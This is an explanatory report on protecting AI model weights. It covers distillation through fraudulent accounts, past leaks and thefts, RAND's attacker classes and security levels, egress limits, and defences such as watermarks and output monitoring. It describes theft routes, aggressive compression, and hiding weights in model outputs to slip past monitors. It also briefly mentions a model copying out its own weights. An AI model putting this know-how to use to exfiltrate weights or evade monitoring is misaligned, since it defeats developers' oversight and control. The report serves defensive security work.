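| Shared warnings | Campaigns spread over several developers | Accounts and addresses that nobody has reported yet | One company's mistake may affect a customer elsewhere |

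Identity checks would not have stopped the Mythos group if Bloomberg's account is correct, because the contractor's employee was a real person with legitimate access. Limiting access to approved devices might have stopped the other members. Uren expects stricter checks to do little against the grey market, since its suppliers already forge documents and recruit people in poor countries to complete checks in person. Stricter checks still make each account more expensive, which matters more to someone who needs 25,000 accounts than to someone who needs one.

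Monitoring across accounts is the most promising defence against distillation, because distillation is visible only across many requests. The agencies recommend looking for accounts that run all day and night, or that reach their maximum use as soon as they are opened. But an honest company's account might look the same when the company connects Claude to its customer service.

Even a good detector can flag many innocent accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. If the detector catches 90 percent of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and 99,750 innocent ones, so about four in five flagged accounts will be innocent. Looking for linked groups of accounts should reduce the errors, although innocent users, such as university staff, may also share a network and a payment method.

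These errors matter more because the agencies want developers to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers, with shallower reasoning or a different style, or to move them to a weaker model without telling them. A warning would let a distiller switch to another account, but it would also let an honest customer complain. The Next Web objects that a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers with no way to know. The agencies also want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but developers must first recognise these users. Experienced distillers may notice the changes anyway because, according to the advisory, they test the quality of answers for signs of countermeasures.

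Developers can also add controlled noise to every answer, a method called differential privacy, which makes the model harder to copy. Help Net Security notes that stronger protection can make the model less accurate. Any loss of accuracy affects all customers, whereas altering answers only for suspected accounts leaves other customers unaffected.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would limit this loss by combining automated checks with zero data retention. However, retaining no data might make it harder to investigate a slow campaign months later.

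Shared warnings help because a distiller can divide its requests among several developers and cloud services, so no single company sees the whole campaign. Anthropic already passes technical signs of distillation to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not say who would organise a wider exchange or what legal protection its members would have. Without such protection, competitors may be reluctant to tell one another about their customers.

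Governments could also punish the companies that benefit. Anthropic suggested this for Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York and operations in the United States. Uren thinks penalties on particular companies are more promising than stricter account checks, but doubts that the US government will impose them. In June it was due to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

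## Have model weights been stolen, and what would a thief gain?

A thief who copies a model's weights does not depend on a server that the developer can switch off, unlike someone who distils the model or borrows a customer's account. Since 2022, outsiders have obtained the weights of at least four models that their developers had restricted or not yet released. But there is no public proof that anyone has taken the weights of a leading closed model from the company that made it.

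### The public record

The table grades six of the best-known cases by what the outsiders got. It leaves out the 2022 Stable Diffusion leak because Stability AI was about to publish those weights anyway.

| Case | How control failed | What outsiders got | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, an image-generation service, 2022 | An intruder entered its code repositories | Source code and model weights | Theft of weights |
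| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Someone shared a copy meant for approved researchers | Full weights | Leak of weights |
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | An intruder read internal messages | Discussions of AI designs | Theft of information, no weights reported |
| Google, 2022–23 | An engineer uploaded files to his own account | More than 2,000 pages about chips and software | Theft of trade secrets, no weights reported |
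| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee shared a copy | Compressed weights of an older model | Leak of weights |
| Fireworks AI, a model host, 2026 | Criminals broke in, once through a supplier | Access keys, datasets and reportedly weights | Probable theft of weights, models unknown |

The clearest case of theft is the break-in at NovelAI, which happened days after the company launched its image generator. NovelAI confirmed the theft of proprietary software and source code, and the files that then spread online also contained the weights of its image models. Hobbyists blended these weights into other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights, which is hard to reconcile with this case unless the finding covers only leading general-purpose models.

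Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. By 3 March a download link had appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Within days a programmer had published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Meta could check who the researchers were and why they wanted the model, but it could not stop one of them from sharing the file.

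The Mistral leak did less damage. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model on Hugging Face, and people noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's paid service. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, and Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2, which was already public.

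In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their work, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and is not reported to have taken any weights. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

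### The trial of Linwei Ding

The Google case is the best documented, because it went to trial. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded confidential pages to his personal account on Google's cloud service, according to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. According to the original indictment, he first pasted the material into a note-taking program and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

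During this time he discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan, without telling Google. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his identification card to make him appear to be in the office. The stolen pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. This information could help a company train its own models, but weights do not appear in the published descriptions of the trade secrets.

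A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence could not show Ding "knew or intended" at the time of the uploads that he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding on the remaining counts to 12 months in prison less one day. He thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

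The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related firms. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

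The prosecutors had the files, the defendant and documents from his company, including his application to a government-backed talent programme. They still could not convince the judge that he had meant to help the Chinese government when he took the files. Proving a state's involvement in a theft by unknown hackers would be even harder.

### The Fireworks break-ins

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two attacks on Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, a criminal group stole billing information and digital keys that give access to other systems. In the second, on 24 October, intruders used a breach at a cloud supplier to reach the company's development machines, where they obtained datasets and "other AI-related data".

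Inc. Russia, citing a company statement, lists model weights among the data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's, says the first attack exposed partly built models in some cases. Since Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, these were probably versions that customers had retrained. A competitor might want such a model, but it would give a hacker little general ability beyond that of models already available to download.

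The stolen keys did wider damage. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said an attacker started with a key Cursor had given Fireworks and eventually published a malicious extension. Uber had to warn almost 150,000 drivers about stolen personal data.

### Why few known cases prove little

*AI Weights*, a trade press article in SecurityWeek, points out that an advanced attacker could copy model weights without altering the original, so the owner might never know.

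An owner that discovers a breach may stay silent, as OpenAI did for more than a year after its forum was breached. Even if weights had been stolen, California's law would not necessarily have required OpenAI to report it, because that duty applies only if the theft leads to death or injury.

Most known losses of weights became public because somebody posted the files or a company had to warn its customers. An intelligence agency would have no reason to post a stolen model. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The most advanced intruders usually stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them.

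A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. If there have been k thefts and each has a probability d of becoming public, then:

chance that the public knows of none = (1 − d)^k

Suppose a careful theft by a state has a 10 percent chance of becoming public. One such theft would have a 90 percent chance of staying hidden, and five would have a 59 percent chance of all staying hidden. If the thefts were careless and each had an 80 percent chance of exposure, five would almost certainly have produced at least one public case. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence against a series of careless thefts, but it provides very little evidence about whether one careful theft has occurred.

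Anthropic says several Chinese developers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. A company that already had Claude's weights would hardly need to do this, so it is some better evidence against widespread theft. But a spy agency might have the weights and not share them with commercial companies.

In April 2026, US senators wrote to nine AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and requested answers by 20 May. They asked how the companies check staff with special access and how many Chinese nationals can reach the weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). The number of Chinese nationals with access is a crude measure of risk because it leaves out every other employee who could copy the weights.

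Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked more directly on 30 September, when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI requesting data on every known attempt by China or another hostile group to gain illegal access to their weights. He also asked about the companies' defences, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation. Khanna warned that China could erase the American lead by stealing one advanced model, and that a hostile non-state group could use one to endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately comment, and none appears to have published an answer.

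Even full answers would cover only the attempts that the companies had detected. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), set its priorities with help from more than 20 specialists in AI, security and government. Its top priority is a national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, followed by a trusted system for sharing reports of incidents. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security, so they have a stake in the subject. Still, a shared record would at least let one developer learn from an intrusion at another.

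### Who could steal the weights?

RAND's 2024 study sorts possible thieves into five "operational capacity categories". Thieves in each category can do everything that those in lower categories can.

| Class | Typical attacker | Roughly comparable resources |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One skilled person for several days, with $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional | One skilled person for several weeks, with $10,000 |
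| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced hackers for several months, with $1 million, or someone who already has access |
| OC4 | Leading state agency on an ordinary operation | 100 specialists for a year, with $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists for years, with $1 billion |

The study then lists 38 ways to advance towards a model's weights, in nine groups. A real theft would usually combine several of them.

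| Group | Number of routes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Use of software flaws, known or unknown |
| Compromising logins | 4 | Deceived employees, weak or exposed passwords |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Faults in the systems that check identity |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Wrong settings, less protected copies |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, distillation |
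| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that escape from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, break-ins, military seizure |
| Supply chain | 3 | Suppliers' equipment, code and access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a spy in a job |

RAND consulted 32 experts and scored how feasible each route to stealing weights was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one class of state attacker. That leaves up to 30 routes open to criminals, insiders or amateurs. RAND gives the example of a $180 USB cable that can give a remote attacker full control of a device.

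These scores are for a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary security, and any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights counts. They do not measure the chance of stealing Claude or GPT-6. A good developer should be a harder target than the average company, but it also faces many attempts, and only one has to succeed.

The experts mostly agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do, but disagreed more about states, especially about attacks that read faint signals from equipment. They also agreed that insiders were a serious danger. An insider may already have permission to reach the weights, know which copy has the weakest protection, and understand what the monitoring would detect. Ding uploaded files for about a year. A state can also combine an insider with hackers, for example by paying an employee to connect a device that lets the hackers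 into a closed network.

Suppliers create similar openings. A developer may depend on one company for chips, another for a data centre and hundreds for software, and an intruder can start with the least careful of them. Physical access is also a risk, because some people must enter the buildings to repair equipment. A developer also has little protection against its own government, which may be able to send in agents or force staff to help.

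All six cases in the first table fit the lower three classes, although some intruders have not been publicly identified. The cases show that insiders, customers and ordinary criminals can defeat weak protection, but they are almost no evidence of how a leading developer would fare against a state that had spent years preparing.

RAND's estimates may also be out of date. Its experts treated the ability to find many unknown software flaws as rare and disputed, but OpenAI's Astra later found several in a browser in little more than a day. Criminals with such a model could attempt operations that once needed a much larger team, although defenders can use the same models to repair their systems. Gekker and colleagues also list attacks by AI systems on their host computers as a subject for study. These would include a model copying out its own weights.

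### What does a stolen copy provide?

A thief gets a working model without paying to develop it or being monitored by the developer, and can train away its refusals. A thief with a restricted model's weights can therefore use all of its hacking ability, including the part that the developer withholds from most vetted customers.

A thief can also use the copy to work out how to attack the original. Someone could try millions of prompts in private to find one that gets past the model's refusals, then use it on the hosted version. SecurityWeek notes that if the model detects bank fraud, criminals could study the copy to learn how to avoid detection.

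The thief would still need equipment to run the model. Developers do not publish the sizes of their closed models, but Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes give a sense of the scale. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the thief would need at least 12 to hold a file that size and would probably use two servers with eight chips each. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, renting 16 chips for a year would cost about $420,000. A large criminal group could afford this, but 16 chips could serve only a limited number of users or automated attackers at once. The group would also need engineers to replace the developer's private software for running the model.

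A stolen model's advantage shrinks over time. Its knowledge stops at the end of its training, while the developer goes on to build better models. Open-weight models also catch up in hacking about 4 to 7 months after a model's release, so a thief who copies the model on release day has about that long before others can download something similar. If the thief takes it three months later, the advantage lasts only one to four months. If the thief takes it two months before release, while only the developer's staff can use it, the advantage lasts six to nine months.

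Ding's files would probably have stayed useful for longer than model weights, because a company that learns how to build a better AI supercomputer can use that knowledge for every model it trains afterwards.

### Criminals, rivals and states

The same file would be worth different things to different thieves.

| | Criminal group | Rival company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benefit | Attacks and fraud without refusals, or a ransom from the developer | A shortcut in building its own models | Secret use for espionage, military work and research |
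| Main obstacle | Few chips and specialists | Lawsuits, sanctions and the risk of recognition | Few, if it has enough advanced chips |
| Effect of ageing | Large, once a free model is nearly as good | Moderate, since the copy can help train the next model | Smaller, if it can steal again |

Of the possible thieves, a criminal group may gain the least from running the model but do the most damage, because it could publish the weights if the developer refused to pay a ransom. Every other attacker would then have them too, whereas a state would normally keep its copy to itself.

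Distillation is often safer for a rival company than stealing weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities that its companies extracted from American models. A company that distils a model risks losing its accounts, while one that sells a stolen model risks the owner recognising it. Users connected the leaked Mistral model with its maker within a few days. A rival could avoid recognition by keeping the stolen copy private and using it to write training examples and grade its own model's answers, without the limits on a normal account.

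A state has the most ways to benefit from stolen weights. It can give the model to intelligence officers who already have targets, tools and experience, and keep them supplied with chips. Its hackers could also use the model to break into the developer again and steal the next version.

### Does theft matter if open models are only months behind?

If attackers can download a comparable model in five months, that is a good reason to think that stealing an old model makes little difference. Nobody gains much by stealing a closed model that is already worse than a free one, and most criminals can do their work with models they can download.

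The argument is much weaker for a new model with a restricted ability, because a staged release is meant to provide the months before others catch up. Suppose a thief gets the model one month after defenders do, while everyone else waits five months for an open-weight equivalent. The earlier formula gives the share of flaws still unrepaired in each case.

| Time for unrepaired flaws to halve | Open when the thief gets the model | Open when everyone else does |
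|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 18% |
| 7.5 months | 91% | 63% |

The theft adds the most harm where repairs are quick. A browser maker that would have fixed more than four-fifths of its flaws in five months has fixed less than a third when the thief arrives. A slow organisation would have been badly exposed even without the theft. Defenders may also not know about the theft, and so keep making repairs at their normal pace when they should be hurrying.

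The estimate of 4 to 7 months applies only to hacking, and only while somebody keeps publishing advanced weights. DeepSeek's new policy might lead it to withhold a model with dangerous abilities in biology, for example. If other developers did the same, the public might wait years for an equivalent, and a stolen copy would keep its value until then. A developer that cannot protect every model equally should therefore prioritize its newest models, including unreleased ones, and any model with an ability that nobody else is likely to publish.

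## What would protect weights from a determined state?

RAND matched each of its five classes of thief with a level of security that should stop it. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
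| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few central copies, restricted software for every use of the weights, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers |

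RAND assumes that some defences will fail, partly because a state may have a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. It therefore calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024, it thought SL5 could not yet be achieved. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

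### The first draft of an SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level into detailed requirements. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026 and published in May, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI developers and data-centre companies. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described the group's aim as making SL5 an option for American developers within three years. The draft sets a target of 2028 or 2029, when developers should be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

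The design centres on a "weight enclave", a group of isolated computers in one building that hold the protected model. A larger research network surrounds the enclave and has no connection to outside networks. Researchers on this network can send requests to the model, but only a limited amount of data can come back. The enclave's computers run only code that the developer has tested and signed, so nobody can write and try out a program there.

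The building must meet standards based on those for rooms that hold American intelligence secrets. It has interlocking doors and generally no windows, and nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Two people with the highest clearance must always be present, and everyone else needs an escort. Metal enclosures around the computers reduce the power of escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

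The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff programmes. It leaves most other controls, and specific defences against a model that tries to copy itself out, to later versions. It also sets no figure for the limit on outgoing data and leaves open whether a company can credibly certify its own buildings.

Because the network has no outside connections, a developer could not use it to serve the public or partners, such as those in Project Glasswing, who send requests from their own offices. RAND also called for more research on how to serve customers at SL5. For now, a developer would have to choose between SL5 and remote customers for each model. The task force's main use case is a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, and remote customers matter less to such a company.

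Thiergart and colleagues give no cost estimate and do not quantify the burden on research. Researchers would have to wait for tests and signatures before running code in the enclave. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives, so a company with several sites could not train one protected model across them over a network. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make multi-site training infeasible.

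### Fewer copies and fewer people

Strong security around one copy of a model achieves little if a thief can take another from a backup server, and developers create many copies in ordinary work. During training, they save checkpoints, which are snapshots that let them resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards do not protect checkpoints adequately. After release, developers put more copies on chips in many data centres, some of which belong to other companies.

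Limiting how many people have access reduces the risk in the same way as limiting the number of partner organisations. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance per year of stealing the weights or letting a spy use their account, the chance that at least one does so that year is 63 percent with 1,000 people and 3 percent with 30. Some of RAND's experts insisted on reducing the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

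Developers can avoid much of this conflict by letting people use a model but not copy it. At SL3, researchers would use software that runs their experiments and returns the results but cannot send them the full weights. The danger would then come mainly from the administrators who maintain that software and from intruders who find a flaw in it.

Two-person approval makes it harder for one of those administrators to act alone. Under the draft SL5 standard, two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights or their encryption keys, and at least one must have the highest clearance if the operation is on the weights. The developer can also split a key so that neither person can use it alone. An employee who wanted to copy the weights, as Linwei Ding copied Google's files, would need an accomplice. But a state could bribe or threaten both people, and a busy colleague might approve a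 request without checking it. Changing the pairs regularly makes collusion harder.

Vetting can keep some spies out of these jobs. The draft has five levels of staff clearance and a background questionnaire modelled on the US government's. At the top two levels, the developer also interviews applicants and their references. It repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months, and people with higher clearances must report foreign contacts and travel. But private companies cannot search intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5. They also leave open how to screen foreign staff to the same standard and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow enough monitoring.

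### Encrypting weights while the model runs

Developers can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. An intruder who controls the computer around the chip may then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by creating a protected area in the hardware that other programs, and even the data centre's owner, cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as a next step. Specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities.

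*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes gaps in current products. Nvidia's recent chips control which programs can read their memory, but they leave the weights there unencrypted because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Someone who can physically tamper with the chip might be able to read them. The protection also has to cover every computer that runs the model, so one older machine without it can expose the weights.

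Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that found delays of about 10 to 20 percent, and say that most models run without this protection. If the number of answers fell in proportion to the delay, a company spending $1 billion a year on computing for customers would need to spend roughly $100 million to $200 million more to provide as many answers. This is only an illustration, but an expense of that size might make a company hesitate to adopt the protection.

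The paper's own system, CloakLM, is a cheaper partial defence. It scatters the weights around the chip's memory, so a thief who copies the memory gets pieces in an unknown order. It doesn't stop an intruder who takes over the computer's operating system and can find out where each piece belongs.

Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can refuse access to the rest of the computer, encrypt the links between chips and detect tampering. They don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time. Developers have to request these features years ahead, before the chip's design is final. Even with such chips, an intruder might combine several permitted operations, each harmless alone, to move the weights out.

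### Isolated networks and trusted suppliers

An isolated network stops hackers from reaching the weights directly over the internet, but an employee could still carry them out on a hidden drive, and states have found ways into isolated systems before. RAND lists the Iranian nuclear programme among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

Training data, software updates and replacement parts must also enter the network, and any of them could carry an attack. Under the draft standard, outside data stays in a separate area while automated tools screen it for content such as training examples that secretly teach a model to misbehave, and people review suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available tools cannot reliably detect such content from a sophisticated attacker.

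To reduce the risk from suppliers, developers would inspect parts for signs of tampering, sometimes with X-rays. They would also put two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. Developers have much less choice of supplier for AI chips, which come from only a few companies. A spy who altered a chip during manufacture could bypass all the protections that depend on it.

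### How much can an egress limit do?

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave the computers that hold the weights. It can slow an intruder who has got past the other digital defences, even if nobody has noticed the break-in. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, take up about 1,000 gigabytes.

| Outgoing data | Time to send the full file | Time if a thief shrinks it fivefold |
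|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | Under 3 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 20 days |

The delay is useful only if the developer detects the thief in time. With a 1 percent chance of detection each day, the developer has a 63 percent chance of catching the thief within 100 days, but only 18 percent within 20. If better monitoring raises the daily chance to 5 percent, the developer has a 99 percent chance within 100 days and 64 percent within 20. The draft standard requires hardware to enforce the cap, since an intruder might be able to change a software setting.

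A thief can compress a model's weights more than a developer normally would. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that developers need a compressed model to run quickly, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later by retraining. They compressed a small model about 16-fold, and after retraining it scored 54.9 percent on a general knowledge test, down from 56.5 percent originally. A larger model, compressed slightly less and retrained much less, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent.

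The researchers' suggestion that compression could exceed 100-fold is much less certain. They based it on how closely a larger model's compressed weights resembled the originals, but did not fully test whether that model still worked, and they tested no frontier model. The fivefold reduction in the table is roughly tenfold by their measure, because their models started at two bytes per parameter. A thief willing to pay for retraining could plausibly achieve that reduction, but nobody has publicly shown it for a leading closed model.

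Brown and colleagues also estimated how long theft would take if an intruder had to hide the weights in a model's ordinary answers to fake customers:

days needed = size of the file ÷ (accounts × data per account per day × share of the data that can hide weights)

They assumed a 3,600-gigabyte model, up to 200,000 fake accounts, and hidden data in a tenth of the output. Their formula gives these results.

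| What each account receives per day | Full file | File shrunk 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same, plus half an hour of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the researchers themselves describe the 32-fold reduction as extreme. Still, they show that the kind of output matters as much as the size of the model. A developer can slow a thief greatly by producing images and speech on separate machines, so that the computers holding the language model's weights send out only text.

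The figures also help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, a cap of 10 gigabytes a day could serve about 330,000 users. A service with 100 million users would send out 3,000 gigabytes a day, three times the size of the trillion-parameter model, so a total cap low enough to protect the weights would cut off most of its customers. A model restricted to a few hundred organisations is much easier to protect this way, so a narrow release can reduce the risk of theft as well as misuse.

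### Making stolen weights harder to hide or use

Brown and colleagues tested three other defences. In one, they retrained a model to make its weights harder to compress, but the difficulty rose by only 3 to 10 percent. In another, they changed the weights at intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, but recovering the whole model seemed much harder.

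The most promising defence was a watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. It took a tenth of a second to add and survived ordinary retraining, but the researchers did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark could help a developer prove that a rival's product used stolen weights and identify which copy leaked, but it can't prevent theft and would achieve little against a state that never let outsiders examine the model.

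Developers can also check whether a model's answers contain hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such checks with egress limits and a rule that every outgoing message must answer an incoming request. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a related method on four models. In those tests, some careful attackers stayed undetected for 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

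At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 270 trillion tokens to send 1,000 gigabytes, which is too many to be practical. A 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, the length of a long report. Output checks can therefore help protect the weights, but not the key to an encrypted copy that a thief has obtained elsewhere.

### What have developers achieved?

No leading developer appears to claim to have reached SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice falls short of it. The institute, which hosts the task force, also informally judges that developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that new data centres are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states.

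When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and early limits on outgoing data. It aimed them mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim they would stop a state that specifically targeted the company. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also mentions the limits on outgoing data, but it cites Anthropic's own account, so it does not independently confirm them.

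Other developers' documents are harder to compare. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels from RAND's scale for models with dangerous capabilities, but these are targets and do not show which level the company has reached. When OpenAI tightened the protection of Astra's weights, it did not say which attackers the new measures would stop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

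No published audit appears to place any developer on RAND's scale. Security chiefs or their deputies from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft SL5 standard, but this does not certify either company. The field lacks an agreed method for such an audit, and the specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing a method seventh in importance. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 at a workshop in July. Once such standards are complete, an auditor could publish the level a company had reached without revealing details that would help an attacker.

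### Ideas are harder to contain than weights

A developer can keep weights on a few guarded computers, but the methods it used to train them are spread across notes, code, messages and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's companion to its study of weights, examines how to protect these methods. It defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design knowledge that substantially improves AI systems.

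Such insights can be valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A company that stole two years of such improvements could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power. As with Ding's files, the stolen knowledge would also help it train later models.

An egress limit is almost useless for protecting a method that fits on a page, such as an unpublished attack on encryption. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a page of text could leave in a fraction of a second. An employee could also reveal the method in a conversation, at a conference or by leaving a screen visible. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could exploit such human weaknesses.

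The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people understand a whole project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, one for each of the same five classes of attacker. The first two levels mostly require ordinary good practice. At the third, a company adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme to detect insider threats. At the top two, it may need shielded rooms, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

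These restrictions could slow research more than protecting weights does, because researchers need to discuss ideas but seldom need to copy a whole model. A developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. It should still protect the weights, because someone who examines them may learn some of the methods behind them.

### Is protection against states worth attempting?

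If the sceptics among RAND's experts are right, a sufficiently determined state will always be able to steal the weights. But SL5 does not require a perfect defence, and even a six-month delay could leave a state with little advantage in hacking, because open-weight models may have caught up by then. SL4 is worthwhile even without SL5. According to RAND, the leading states can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that require SL5 to stop. To steal weights from a developer at SL4, a state would have to use one of these few top-priority operations.

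A more serious objection is that strict security slows research. Suppose it slows a developer by 10 percent, so that the developer loses 1.2 months of progress in a year. Suppose also that the nearest rival is nine months behind and would catch up completely by stealing the weights. Security then preserves more of the lead than it gives up only if it reduces the yearly chance of theft by more than about 13 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm an attacker could do with the model, which would justify more security. On the same assumptions, a developer with a one-month lead would have little commercial reason to accept the delay, even if its model were dangerous.

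Developers can reduce the burden by applying the strictest rules only to their most dangerous models. The draft standard allows less risky models to run outside the enclave, along with experiments that do not need direct access to the protected weights. According to IAPS, building security in from the start is also simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Under the task force's plan, which follows this reasoning, a developer would prepare the buildings and chips now but accept the daily restrictions only when it needed them.

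SL5 would probably require government help with vetting, intelligence about attackers and some equipment that private companies cannot normally buy. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, facilities and staff procedures. A speaker in *Compute in America* suggests the government could speed up energy development for data-centre builders in return for adequate security. Public funding is easiest to justify for protection against states, because a theft could harm people far beyond the company that lost its model. But a government that supplies guards, equipment and clearances also gains influence over the developer, and could use that influence to decide who gets the model.

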